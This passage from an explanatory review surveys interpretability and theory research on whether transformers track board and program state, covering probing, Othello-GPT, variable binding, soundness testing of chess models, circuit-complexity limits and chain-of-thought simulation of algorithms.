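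So local rules explain much of how Othello-GPT predicts legal moves, but not all of it, and nobody has found a single mechanism that updates the whole board. A person could update the board by applying s' = T(s, a) after every move, but the network has too few layers to do this. Nanda and colleagues found that it encodes which discs each move flips, which is the difference between one state and the next, but they note that applying these changes in sequence would take one layer per move. A game can have up to 60 moves, and the network has eight layers.

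For Othello, a complete set of local rules would be as accurate as one general rule, because the board has a limited number of lines. But a program can include an assignment such as `x = x*2 - i`, which works for any whole numbers, so no finite list of remembered cases can cover it.

### A board that the network does not use

An encoding can be accurate without affecting the output. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks of several sizes. The smallest, with a single layer, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover most of the board state from its activations. But when they changed the encoded board in a one-layer network, its predictions did not change accordingly.

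Hazineh and colleagues found the same mismatch inside the eight-layer network. Changing the encoded board affected the network's moves in the middle layers but not in the last two, where the probes were most accurate (99.5%). They suggest that the network finishes computing the board in its middle layers, uses it from there to choose moves, and no longer needs the encoding that remains in the last layers.

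The results also depend on the stage of the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found that the correct set of legal moves could be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, most of the remaining empty squares become legal moves, so the network may use a simpler method to find them. Interventions by Hazineh and colleagues also worked less well late in the game, but Nanda and colleagues, who changed every layer instead of one, could still control late moves with only 0.11 errors on average. The network probably uses both the board and a simpler method.

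Othello-GPT's predictions also get worse towards the end of the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. The error rate of 0.01% doesn't reflect this because it counts only the top prediction. Cao and colleagues also trained probes that could tell whether a move was illegal because its square was occupied, because it trapped nothing, or because it was the other player's turn. The paper leaves open whether the network uses these distinctions.

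### How a network looks up a variable

In a board game, the squares are always the same. A program invents its own names, and a model has to connect each name to its current value, which researchers call variable binding. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, traced how a small transformer does this. Its training programs had 17 lines, and this shortened one shows the format:

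```
k = 3
m = k
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. To answer 8, the network has to follow z to q, q to b and b to 8, and ignore k and m. The chains had up to four links. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 450,000 such programs, and it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

To trace the mechanism, they ran the network on a program and on a copy in which only the number at the start of the chain was different, say 5 instead of 8. They then took activations from the second run and put them into the first, one place at a time. If the answer changed from 8 to 5, the network was using the number stored at that place. For the program above, the results suggest these steps:

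1. At the 8 in `b = 8`, the activations hold both the number 8 and the name b. They use different directions for the two, so the position works like a memory cell with an address and a content.
2. In layers 6 to 9, attention heads copy the 8 along the chain, first to the b in `q = b` and then to the q in `z = q`. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.)
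3. By layer 10, the 8 has reached the z in the question.
4. In layer 11, three heads copy it to the final colon, where the network gives its answer.

One head took part in two successive links of the chain, which suggests that the network reuses some components instead of learning each link separately. Wu and colleagues also swapped only the directions that encode the number, or only those that encode the name. The answer changed as predicted 92% of the time for the number and 87% of the time for the name.

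The network also kept a shortcut from early in training, when it learned to answer with the number on the first line. This was often right because long chains tended to start there, but accuracy stayed at about 56% until the network learned to follow chains. The finished network still copied a number on the first line straight to the final colon after layer 1, and the slower chain-following mechanism overrode it when it was wrong. One network can therefore contain both a general procedure and a rule of thumb, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

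Wu and colleagues could trace the number only partway through chains of four links. They also found that the network tracks only the part of the program state needed for the answer. Every answer in their task is a digit that already appears in the program, so the network can solve it by copying, which would not be enough for a program that does arithmetic.

Larger models trained on ordinary text have comparable mechanisms. Davies and colleagues (2023), whose work Wu and colleagues review, traced variable lookup in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to nine attention heads and one block of neurons. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes how a model retrieves one of two items that a text links together by moving a pointer to the item, whereas Wu and colleagues' network moves the value itself. The model copies the pointer onto the other item, carries it to the last token, and only there follows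 it to the wanted item.

### Final values in executed code

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, looked for variables' values in the activations of four code models reading real Python. They ran standard solutions to the problems in MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short programming exercises, and recorded the variables. They then trained probes to read a variable's final value from the activations. The models themselves predicted these values correctly 70% to 75% of the time.

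Whether the probes succeeded depends on what one compares them with. Take this program:

```python
a = 5
b = 7
c = 2
b = a
```

The final value of b is 5. A random guess among the ten digits is right 10% of the time. But someone who can't run the program could still see that it contains only the numbers 5, 7 and 2, and guessing among those is right 33% of the time. A probe might do the same if the activations recorded only which numbers appear in the text. A probe with 35% accuracy would do 3.5 times as well as a guess among ten digits, but barely better than a guess among the three in the program.

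In all four models, the probes' accuracy was within the margin of error of guessing among the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. In three of the models, the probes did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as guessing among all ten possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as guessing among the visible ones. They found the executed value about twice as often as the most recent one (25% against 12%), however, so they may have picked up some information about the run.

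Ravulapalli and Chadha also pushed the activations towards the value the probe had read, to see whether this would correct the models' wrong answers. In the model with the cleanest results, it corrected 49% of them, but pushing towards a wrong value corrected 33%. Wrong values corrected some answers in every model. The corrections are therefore poor evidence that the probe had found the value the model needed.

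Other tests had the same difficulty. In a task about objects in boxes, probes identified an object's initial location with 54% to 87% accuracy, but its final location with at most 29%. On CRUXEval-O, where models predict the outputs of short Python functions, probes identified the input far more accurately than the output. Each model gave only 7 to 12 wrong answers on that test, and Ravulapalli and Chadha had planned for at least 40, so it could not have shown much either way.

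These results don't show that code models fail to represent values they have computed. In another test, six models had to follow a variable through Python programs whose text didn't show the answer. When the models answered wrongly, probes still recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the stricter baseline. Better tests would need to probe for values that don't appear in the code, such as the 11 in the doubling loop.

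### Why a readable answer may go unused

The six models gave wrong answers while their activations held the right ones. It is tempting to conclude that they had worked out the answer and then lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample. A model has to answer 0 or 1, and it gives whichever answer has the higher score:

| Correct answer | Final internal state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
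|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The internal state always equals the correct answer, so a probe is right every time. The model always answers 0, because the score for 0 is 0 and the score for 1 is either −2 or −1. The information still reaches the output, since the score for 1 depends on the correct answer, but the difference is too small to change the model's answer. A probe that is right when the model is wrong therefore can't show where the model went wrong.

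Real models may be in a similar position. In the six models that followed a variable, the value the probe recovered was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's output scores. In another test, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had to recall which of six listed tasks belonged to a name. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one classifier on the model's final internal state and another on its output scores. The first classifier had no detectable advantage on the model's errors.

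Interventions are better evidence of use, but how good they are depends on what they change. Pushing Pythia's activations towards the probe's answer raised the model's accuracy on this task from 32% to 75%. The later layers therefore respond to the push, but the push may do little more than raise the score of the right answer. In the Othello experiments, researchers changed a disc in the network's internal representation of the board, and the network responded with a different set of legal moves. It had to apply something like the rules of the game to get from the changed disc to the new moves.

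A value can also become readable before the rest of the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied this with short Python programs whose answers are single digits. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the answer. They also copied the last token's activations into a second run that contained the question but not the code. If the remaining layers then produced the right digit, the answer was in a form those layers could use.

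In Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter code model, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers (38% of the model's depth) before the model could use it, counting only the cases where both happened. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the model's depth. The method may account for some of this gap. With only ten possible answers, a probe will sometimes be right by chance at an early layer, though the main results held when Chen and colleagues required it to be right at two or three layers in a row. Removing the code also prevents the later layers from going back to it, which they may normally do.

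The comparison between programs is more informative because Chen and colleagues ran the same test on two versions of each computation, one written as a loop and one with the loop unrolled, so that every repetition appears as a separate statement. The answer became readable to a probe at about the same depth in both versions. The versions differed in the next step, where the model turned the readable answer into one it could use, and a probe alone would not have detected that difference.

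## Does correct next-step prediction show that a model has the rules right?

Researchers can also test for a world model without looking inside the network, by giving the model a legal sequence and checking whether the next step it predicts is legal. Othello-GPT passes this test almost perfectly. If a model allowed exactly the right next steps after every possible sequence, no further test would be needed, because a long sequence is legal exactly when each of its steps is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) proves this, but also shows that a predictor can score almost perfectly on the test without storing anything about the state.

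One example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into any column with room until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

### Telling two states apart

A result from the 1950s, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, explains what a next-step test misses. Take strings of brackets nested at most three deep. A string can't close a bracket it hasn't opened, and it can't have more than three open at once. The state is the number of open brackets:

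| Open brackets | Example history | Legal next symbols | Is `))` legal next? | Is `((` legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `()` | `(` | no | yes |
| 1 | `(` | `(` or `)` | no | yes |
| 2 | `((` | `(` or `)` | yes | no |
| 3 | `(((` | `)` | yes | no |

The legal next symbols are the same after `(` and after `((`, so a model that confuses these two states can pass a next-symbol test on both. But `))` is legal only after `((`, so a test of the next two symbols can distinguish the two states.

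According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, however long. For example, `(` and `()(` lead to the same state, but `(` and `((` don't. The smallest automaton for a language has one state for each group of equivalent histories.

Vafa and colleagues built two measures on this idea. Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each token in it a probability above 1%.

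The compression measure compares histories that lead to the same state. A pair scores 0 if the model allows at least one sampled continuation after one history but not the other, and 1 otherwise. Suppose a model follows the bracket rules except that, once a pair of brackets has closed, it never allows more than two open at once. It allows `((` after `(` but not after `()(`, so this pair of histories scores 0 even though the model's next-symbol predictions after both are correct.

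The distinction measure compares histories that lead to different states, such as `((` and `(`. The boundary between these two states is the set of continuations that are legal after `((` but become illegal after `(` only at their last symbol, such as `))`, `)())` and `()))`. Recall is the share of this true boundary that the model gets right, by allowing the continuation after `((` and rejecting it after `(`. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that actually separates the two states.

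Neither compression nor distinction recall is enough on its own. A model that always allows both brackets treats all histories alike, so it scores 1 on compression but 0 on distinction recall.

### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers they had trained on routes through Manhattan. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The true state is the current intersection and the destination. They generated three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths varied to imitate traffic ("noisy"), and random walks.

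| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their predicted next turns were legal 100% of the time, after rounding, and linear probes could read the current intersection from the activations with 91% to 99% accuracy. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But the models' compression scores were poor. The random-walk model scored 1.00 when the test compared only single next turns, but 0.50 when it compared longer continuations.

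The detour test replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced.

The low distinction scores may be partly due to how the measure handles unlikely turns. Shortest routes leave out legal turns that waste time, so a good predictor of these routes should give such turns a very low probability. The measure then counts them as turns the model has ruled out. This can't explain the failures under detours, where the model produced directions that didn't correspond to any street.

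Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route couldn't be explained by real ones. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. The researchers then inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors can't explain the flaws in the model's map.

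### What expert games leave out

The two Othello networks that Li and colleagues trained scored very differently on the same measures. The network trained on synthetic games of random legal moves scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. With 10% of moves replaced by random legal ones, the network trained on synthetic games still produced fully legal games 97% of the time, while the one trained on championship games did so 5% of the time.

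In random play, any legal move may come next, so the best prediction is the set of legal moves. Strong players ignore most legal moves, so a network can predict their games well by learning which moves they prefer, and its training data includes few of the positions they avoid. The amount of data also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on 31 million noisy routes did no better on compression than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest paths.

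Ordinary source code is more like championship games than random ones. Programmers write statements for a purpose and rarely write the odd but legal combinations that would show exactly where a rule applies. A model should therefore learn a language's rules more evenly from random programs, such as the robot programs Jin and Rinard generated, than from the same amount of code from GitHub.

### Does the model use the state to learn something new?

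Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a different approach. A few examples usually fit many possible patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these patterns over others. If a model has learned the states of a system, it should generalise from a few examples according to those states. For the brackets, their "inductive bias probe" would work like this:

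1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1. For example, one open bracket might get 1 and two open brackets 0.
2. Fine-tune the trained model (train it further) on 100 histories with their labels.
3. Collect its predictions for new histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Measure how consistently the fine-tuned models give the same label to histories in the same state, and different labels to histories in different states.

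If `(` is labeled 1, a model that relies on the number of unclosed brackets should also label `()(` as 1. Each of the two scores runs from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

In one test domain, a walk along a line with five positions, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal step, but it scored only 0.48 for histories that led to the same state and 0.68 for histories that led to different states. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state after every symbol, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on move prediction gave no advantage on this test.

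Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states with the same legal next steps, as a model might group `(` with `((`. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at telling different boards apart when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't.

The best-known result concerns planetary orbits. A 109-million-parameter transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead produced a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true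 masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

But a network that fails to transfer may still have a model. It may use the state for its original task but pick up some easier pattern when fine-tuned on 100 examples. At least some Othello networks do use a board, since changing the board they encode changes the moves they predict. Training on games also clearly helped in one of the 2025 paper's tests. When the transformer later learned to identify which colour had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that had not trained on games. The probe did not detect whatever the network had learned about the board that made this possible.

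A network may also have a different model from the one researchers are looking for. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit result to how the transformer received positions. The 2025 experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out distances or forces.

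Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates as plain numbers. When a transformer was given the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, its activations encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. So a transformer can fail a test for Newton's laws because it has learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. But these were new, simplified networks, so the result doesn't establish what the original network had learned.

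For programs, the formula for the doubling loop's final value is the counterpart of Kepler's ellipses. It works only until someone changes the loop body. Predicting what happens after such a change requires a model that transfers, so the probe tests the right thing for that purpose, even if it can't show that a network has no model at all.

### Searching for the move that breaks the model

Average accuracy on ordinary games also doesn't show how a model behaves in the positions it handles worst. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) instead test for soundness in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. A model is sound if its chosen next move is legal after every legal sequence that leaves a move to make. Correct predictions on sampled games, however many, can't prove soundness, because one illegal move after any other legal sequence would refute it.

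An attack program searched for counterexamples in chess, playing White against the model as Black. Each game began with ten moves from the model's training data. On each turn, the program calculated the total probability that the model would give to illegal replies after each legal move, then played the move with the highest total. The attack succeeded if the model's top reply was illegal or wrongly ended the game.

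The models were 86-million-parameter transformers. Some learned to predict the move actually played, and others to spread their probability evenly over the legal moves at each step. The second column below is for models trained on the played move.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary test games | Attack success: trained on the played move | Attack success: trained on all legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
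| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.77% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million by people online | 99.85% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the models was sound, and two with almost the same average accuracy (99.86% and 99.85%) failed in very different shares of attacked games (99.4% and 48.1%).

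Human games seem to give the best result here, whereas expert games did badly in Othello. But Balogh and Jelasity found that the model trained on human games resisted attack mainly in familiar positions. They replaced the opening with random legal moves and used a similar attack, which picks the White move after which the model gives the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The attack's success rate rose from about 38% with familiar openings to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60. A model that predicts good moves tends to bring the game back to positions like those in its training data, which hides the gaps in its rules.

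The length of the games explains much of why training on all legal moves also looks harmful in the table. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models broke down abruptly beyond that point. When White played random moves, the model trained on the played moves of human games failed in 11% of games, and the one trained on all legal moves failed in 91%. But the second model's games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, compared with 50 for the first, so many of them must have come close to the limit or passed it. A model that had learned the rules independently of game length would not break down there, because how pieces move doesn't change after move 150.

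Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board that a probe reads from the activations causes the model's predictions. They trained some models to predict the board as well as the next move. The probes then became almost perfectly accurate on the larger datasets, but the models were hardly any sounder. Another attack, which chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible, was often no better than random play at making the model predict illegal moves. When it succeeded against models trained on the three largest datasets, the illegal move was legal on the probe's board in at most 19% of cases, so errors in the probe's board can't explain most of these failures.

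Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board that can be read from a model's activations has little causal role in most of their models. The evidence is good for the board they measured, but they read it only from the last layer. The chess models might use a board in earlier layers, as Othello-GPT does. Balogh and Jelasity didn't change the encoded board to test this.

### From small networks to programs and large models

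The failure rates in these experiments are weak evidence about today's general language models. Most of the networks had between 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on one kind of sequence, and were never given the rules in words. General language models have been trained on rulebooks and programming manuals, and they can write out intermediate states before they answer.

The argument about states applies to any predictor, however large. Consider two beginnings of a Python program:

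```python
a = [1]; b = a      # both names refer to one list
a = [1]; b = [1]    # two separate lists
```

Printing `a` or `b` gives `[1]` in both cases, so these outputs can't be used to distinguish the two states. If the next statements are `a.append(2)` and `print(b)`, the first program prints `[1, 2]` and the second prints `[1]`. A model could confuse these states and still predict the output of many programs correctly, if few of them later changed a shared list. A good score on output prediction is therefore evidence that a model tracks this difference only if the test includes programs whose output depends on it.

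Programs also differ from the systems in the 2024 study, whose measures assume a finite automaton. Python's integers have no fixed upper limit, so Python programs can have infinitely many states. The definition of soundness doesn't require a finite number of states, and an interpreter can check any counterexample.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2, C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so the same further statements should be consistent with both. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model treats such equivalent descriptions alike. The best of the eight scored 0.53. The measure is harsh, because the researchers tried five further statements for each state and a single inconsistent verdict made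 the score for that state 0. If errors were independent, a model that misjudged about 16% of statements would get roughly GPT-4's score, even with no systematic confusion about the seats.

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of real chess games and asked it to write out the board. They sampled four-move sequences that were legal on GPT-4o's board and checked whether they were also legal on the true one. The share that were legal on both fell from about 0.6 after five moves of the game to 0.015 after fifty, although the probability of a legal next move stayed near one. This is the same gap between legal steps and correct states, but a model may also write out the wrong board for other reasons, such as trouble with the notation.

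The evidence from orbits is weaker. In a small test in the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed to predict the forces on planets, but the prompts included only ten example values for each solar system and didn't identify the numbers as forces.

More recent models make errors even when they are given the rules. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, explicit rules and a list of events, such as moving objects or reflecting a region. The models could reason at length but couldn't use tools, and they had to give the complete final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct grid 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64.

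That fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model had the rules wrong, because occasional slips also add up. If a model processed each event correctly 95% of the time and never recovered from an error, only about 4% of its answers would be right after 64 events. Xu and colleagues also found that every model sometimes gave a wrong answer for a short history but a correct answer for a longer history that included it. This fits occasional slips better than a wrong rule, although later events can also overwrite an earlier error. Asking the same question several times would help separate the two explanations, because random slips should vary between attempts, whereas a wrong rule should produce the same error each time.

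## What can a transformer compute in one pass, and what does writing out the steps add?

Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its board one move at a time. Every transformer has the same problem with long programs, because it produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, however long the program runs. Language models typically have about ten to a little over a hundred layers. At one layer per step, a 12-layer model could follow the doubling loop with `range(3)`, which takes eight steps, but not with `range(20)`, which takes 42.

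To do better, a model has to combine steps instead of taking them one after another. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, explains fairly precisely when this is possible.

### Five objects and a series of shuffles

Theorists often study this question with shuffles instead of programs. Five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and a series of shuffles rearranges them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write each shuffle as five digits, which give the new places of the objects now standing first, second, third, fourth and fifth. So 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the others alone. Here are three shuffles in a row:

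| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| 42315 | D B C A E |
| 12534 | D B A E C |
| 23451 | C D B A E |

The state is the current order, one of 120, and each shuffle is an action. The sequence of shuffles is also a small program. If the variables `a` to `e` hold the five objects, the first shuffle is the line `a, d = d, a`. Mathematicians call the set of all 120 shuffles, with the rule for combining them, the group S5.

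The task matters because of a theorem about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, using gates that take any number of inputs and output 1 if enough of them are 1. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

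Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects through a series of shuffles is complete for NC1, which means that a simple translation turns any problem in the class, such as simulating a finite automaton, into a series of shuffles. A fixed-depth method for tracking the shuffles would therefore give a fixed-depth method for everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. Roughly, this is because an attention layer takes a weighted average over the tokens, and circuits of counting gates can add up many numbers in a fixed depth. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can track five objects through series of every length. This conclusion has several conditions:

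- The network has the same number of layers for inputs of every length.
- It stores numbers with limited precision. The number of bits may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but no faster.
- It answers in one pass, without writing anything in between.
- It must be right at every length. For any single length, a large enough network could do the task.
- TC0 and NC1 really are different.

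Most complexity theorists believe the last condition, that TC0 and NC1 are different, but nobody has proved it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), published in November, still states it as an assumption. An AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, appeared the same month, but it offers no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, as Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the argument against transformers would fail, but that would not show that transformers can do the task.

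### Which programs are this hard?

Most assignments in a program are easier to track than shuffles. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts updates into four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a program sets each variable once. At the next, it may overwrite a variable with a new value, as in `x = 2`. The third level adds updates that use the variable's own value, such as `x = x + 3`, and the hardest adds swaps between variables. At every level, values stay within a fixed range, so the number of states is finite.

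The paper proves that an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision can handle the first three levels at any length with a fixed number of layers. If TC0 ≠ NC1, it can't handle the fourth. With less precise arithmetic, transformers can do less, and the weakest version studied is reliable only at the first level.

The third level is possible because it only requires counting. The final value after a thousand lines of `x = x + 3` depends only on how many lines there are. Shuffles of three objects also reduce to counting. A model can track whether the number of swaps is odd or even and keep a tally of rotations modulo 3, reversing the direction of the tally after each swap. Five is the smallest number of objects whose shuffles can't be broken down into counting in this way.

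It is uncertain how much ordinary code needs the harder levels. The paper took the short Python functions in CRUXEval, unrolled their loops, and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the output. Many functions scored very high and many scored very low. High scores are typical of the two harder levels, so the result suggests that these levels matter for real code. But a high score alone doesn't show that a function is as hard as the shuffles. Summing a list also scores high, because changing any element changes the total, yet a sum is easy to compute in parallel.

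### Combining steps before applying them

Shuffles are associative, meaning we can group them in any way as long as we keep their order. Combining the second and third shuffles above, 12534 and 23451, gives the single shuffle 23145. Applying it to D B C A E gives C D B A E, the same result as before. We can combine the two shuffles without knowing the order of the objects.

The doubling loop works the same way. Its first pass replaces x with 2x, its second replaces the current x with 2x − 1, and its third replaces the current x with 2x − 2. The first two passes combine into 4x − 1, and all three combine into 2(4x − 1) − 2 = 8x − 4. With a starting value of x = 3, this gives 20.

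A network can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight steps take three rounds, 128 take seven, and about a million take twenty. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses this construction to show that a transformer can track the state of a finite automaton with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. With this construction, a fixed number of layers is enough only up to some input length. If each layer does one round, a 12-layer network can combine up to 4,096 steps.

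For modern models with dozens of layers, the theorem about TC0 is therefore a weak limit in practice. A more serious limit for programs is that the combined steps have to stay compact. Two shuffles combine into one shuffle, and two functions of the form ax + b combine into another of the same form. But if the loop body were `x = x*x - i`, the highest power of x would double with each iteration, and the combined formula would soon be far longer than the program. Branches make this worse, because a combined step then has to cover every path the program could take.

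### What trained transformers do with shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas wanted to know whether language models track a series of shuffles one by one, combine them in a tree, or use some method with a fixed depth. They generated a million series of 100 shuffles, some with three objects and some with five, and used 90% of them to train models to give the objects' order after every shuffle. Most of the models were versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters.

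To find out, they copied activations between two runs that differed only in the first shuffle, much as Wu, Geiger and Millière did with programs. They restored the original activations for the first few tokens at one layer of the altered run and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model worked through one shuffle per layer, the number of tokens they had to restore should grow by one with each layer. If it combined shuffles in a tree, that number should roughly double with each layer.

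It roughly doubled, and probes found correct states for exponentially longer series at deeper layers. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They also found no fully fixed-depth method, even for three objects, where such a method exists.

Some models combined the tree with a counting shortcut. Every shuffle, and the whole series, amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps. The three shuffles in the example amount to one, two and four swaps, or seven in total. The final order must therefore be one of the 60 that an odd number of swaps can produce. These models worked out whether the total was odd or even in their early layers and used the tree for the rest.

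Both kinds of model were almost perfect on series up to roughly the length they were trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. The models with the counting shortcut generally failed earlier, though they still got odd or even right for a while after they stopped getting the exact order right. Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which method a model learned. Training a model first to predict odd or even led it to the counting shortcut, and training a new model first on artificial documents with recurring topics led it to the plain tree.

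Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so the tree could in principle handle well over 100 shuffles. The training data may explain why it didn't. A series of 100 shuffles needs only seven rounds, so training never rewarded the model for learning an eighth.

### Writing the steps down

Writing out the steps removes the limit on depth because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, and each pass can use everything written so far. Pérez and colleagues showed in 2021 that transformers can simulate a Turing machine this way, so with enough text they can in principle carry out any computation.

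A Turing machine is a poor model of a real computer, however, because it reads memory by moving along a tape one cell at a time, while a real computer has random access and can go straight to any address. A computer with random access can sort 1,000 items in roughly 10,000 steps (n log n), but simulating those steps on a Turing machine may take around ten million (n² log n). A transformer that had to write a token for every Turing machine step would be far slower than the program it was simulating.

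Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, proved in June that some transformers can avoid this cost. They simulate a machine called the Word RAM, which has numbered memory cells and ordinary instructions for arithmetic, comparison and jumps. The model's text is a log of every write to memory, and old entries stay in it. After the second pass of the doubling loop, the entries for the two variables would read:

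x ← 3, i ← 0, x ← 6, i ← 1, x ← 11, i ← 2

The model then executes the next instruction in four stages:

1. It looks up the latest value of the program counter, the memory cell that records which instruction comes next.
2. It looks up the latest values of the variables in that instruction, here x = 11 and i = 2.
3. It computes the result and the new value of the program counter.
4. It adds both to the log, so that x ← 20 becomes the latest entry for x.

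(The machine's simplest instruction set allows one operation at a time, so `x = x*2 - i` would be two instructions.)

The model uses attention to look up values in the log, where each entry gives an address and a value in binary. It compares the address it needs with every address in the log, and the attention score is highest where all the bits match. If several entries match, the model takes the most recent. A second attention step copies the value stored next to that address. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention that selects exactly one entry, whereas attention in real models always mixes in a little of the others.

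Writing a w-bit number takes at least on the order of w tokens, so an addition or comparison takes tokens in proportion to w. Multiplication and division take many smaller steps and need tokens in proportion to w². Because w grows only with the logarithm of the input's length and the running time, simulating t steps takes about t·log t tokens, or t·log² t if the program multiplies or divides, compared with t² when the simulation goes through a Turing machine.

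The proof covers three kinds of model. In the first, the network's internal vectors get wider as inputs get longer, so longer inputs bring in new parameters that training on short inputs never adjusted. The second has a fixed width but passes vectors as well as ordinary tokens from one reasoning step to the next. The third also has a fixed width but adds a recurrent layer, which carries a state from token to token. It is still unknown whether an ordinary fixed-width transformer that writes ordinary tokens can simulate the machine this efficiently.

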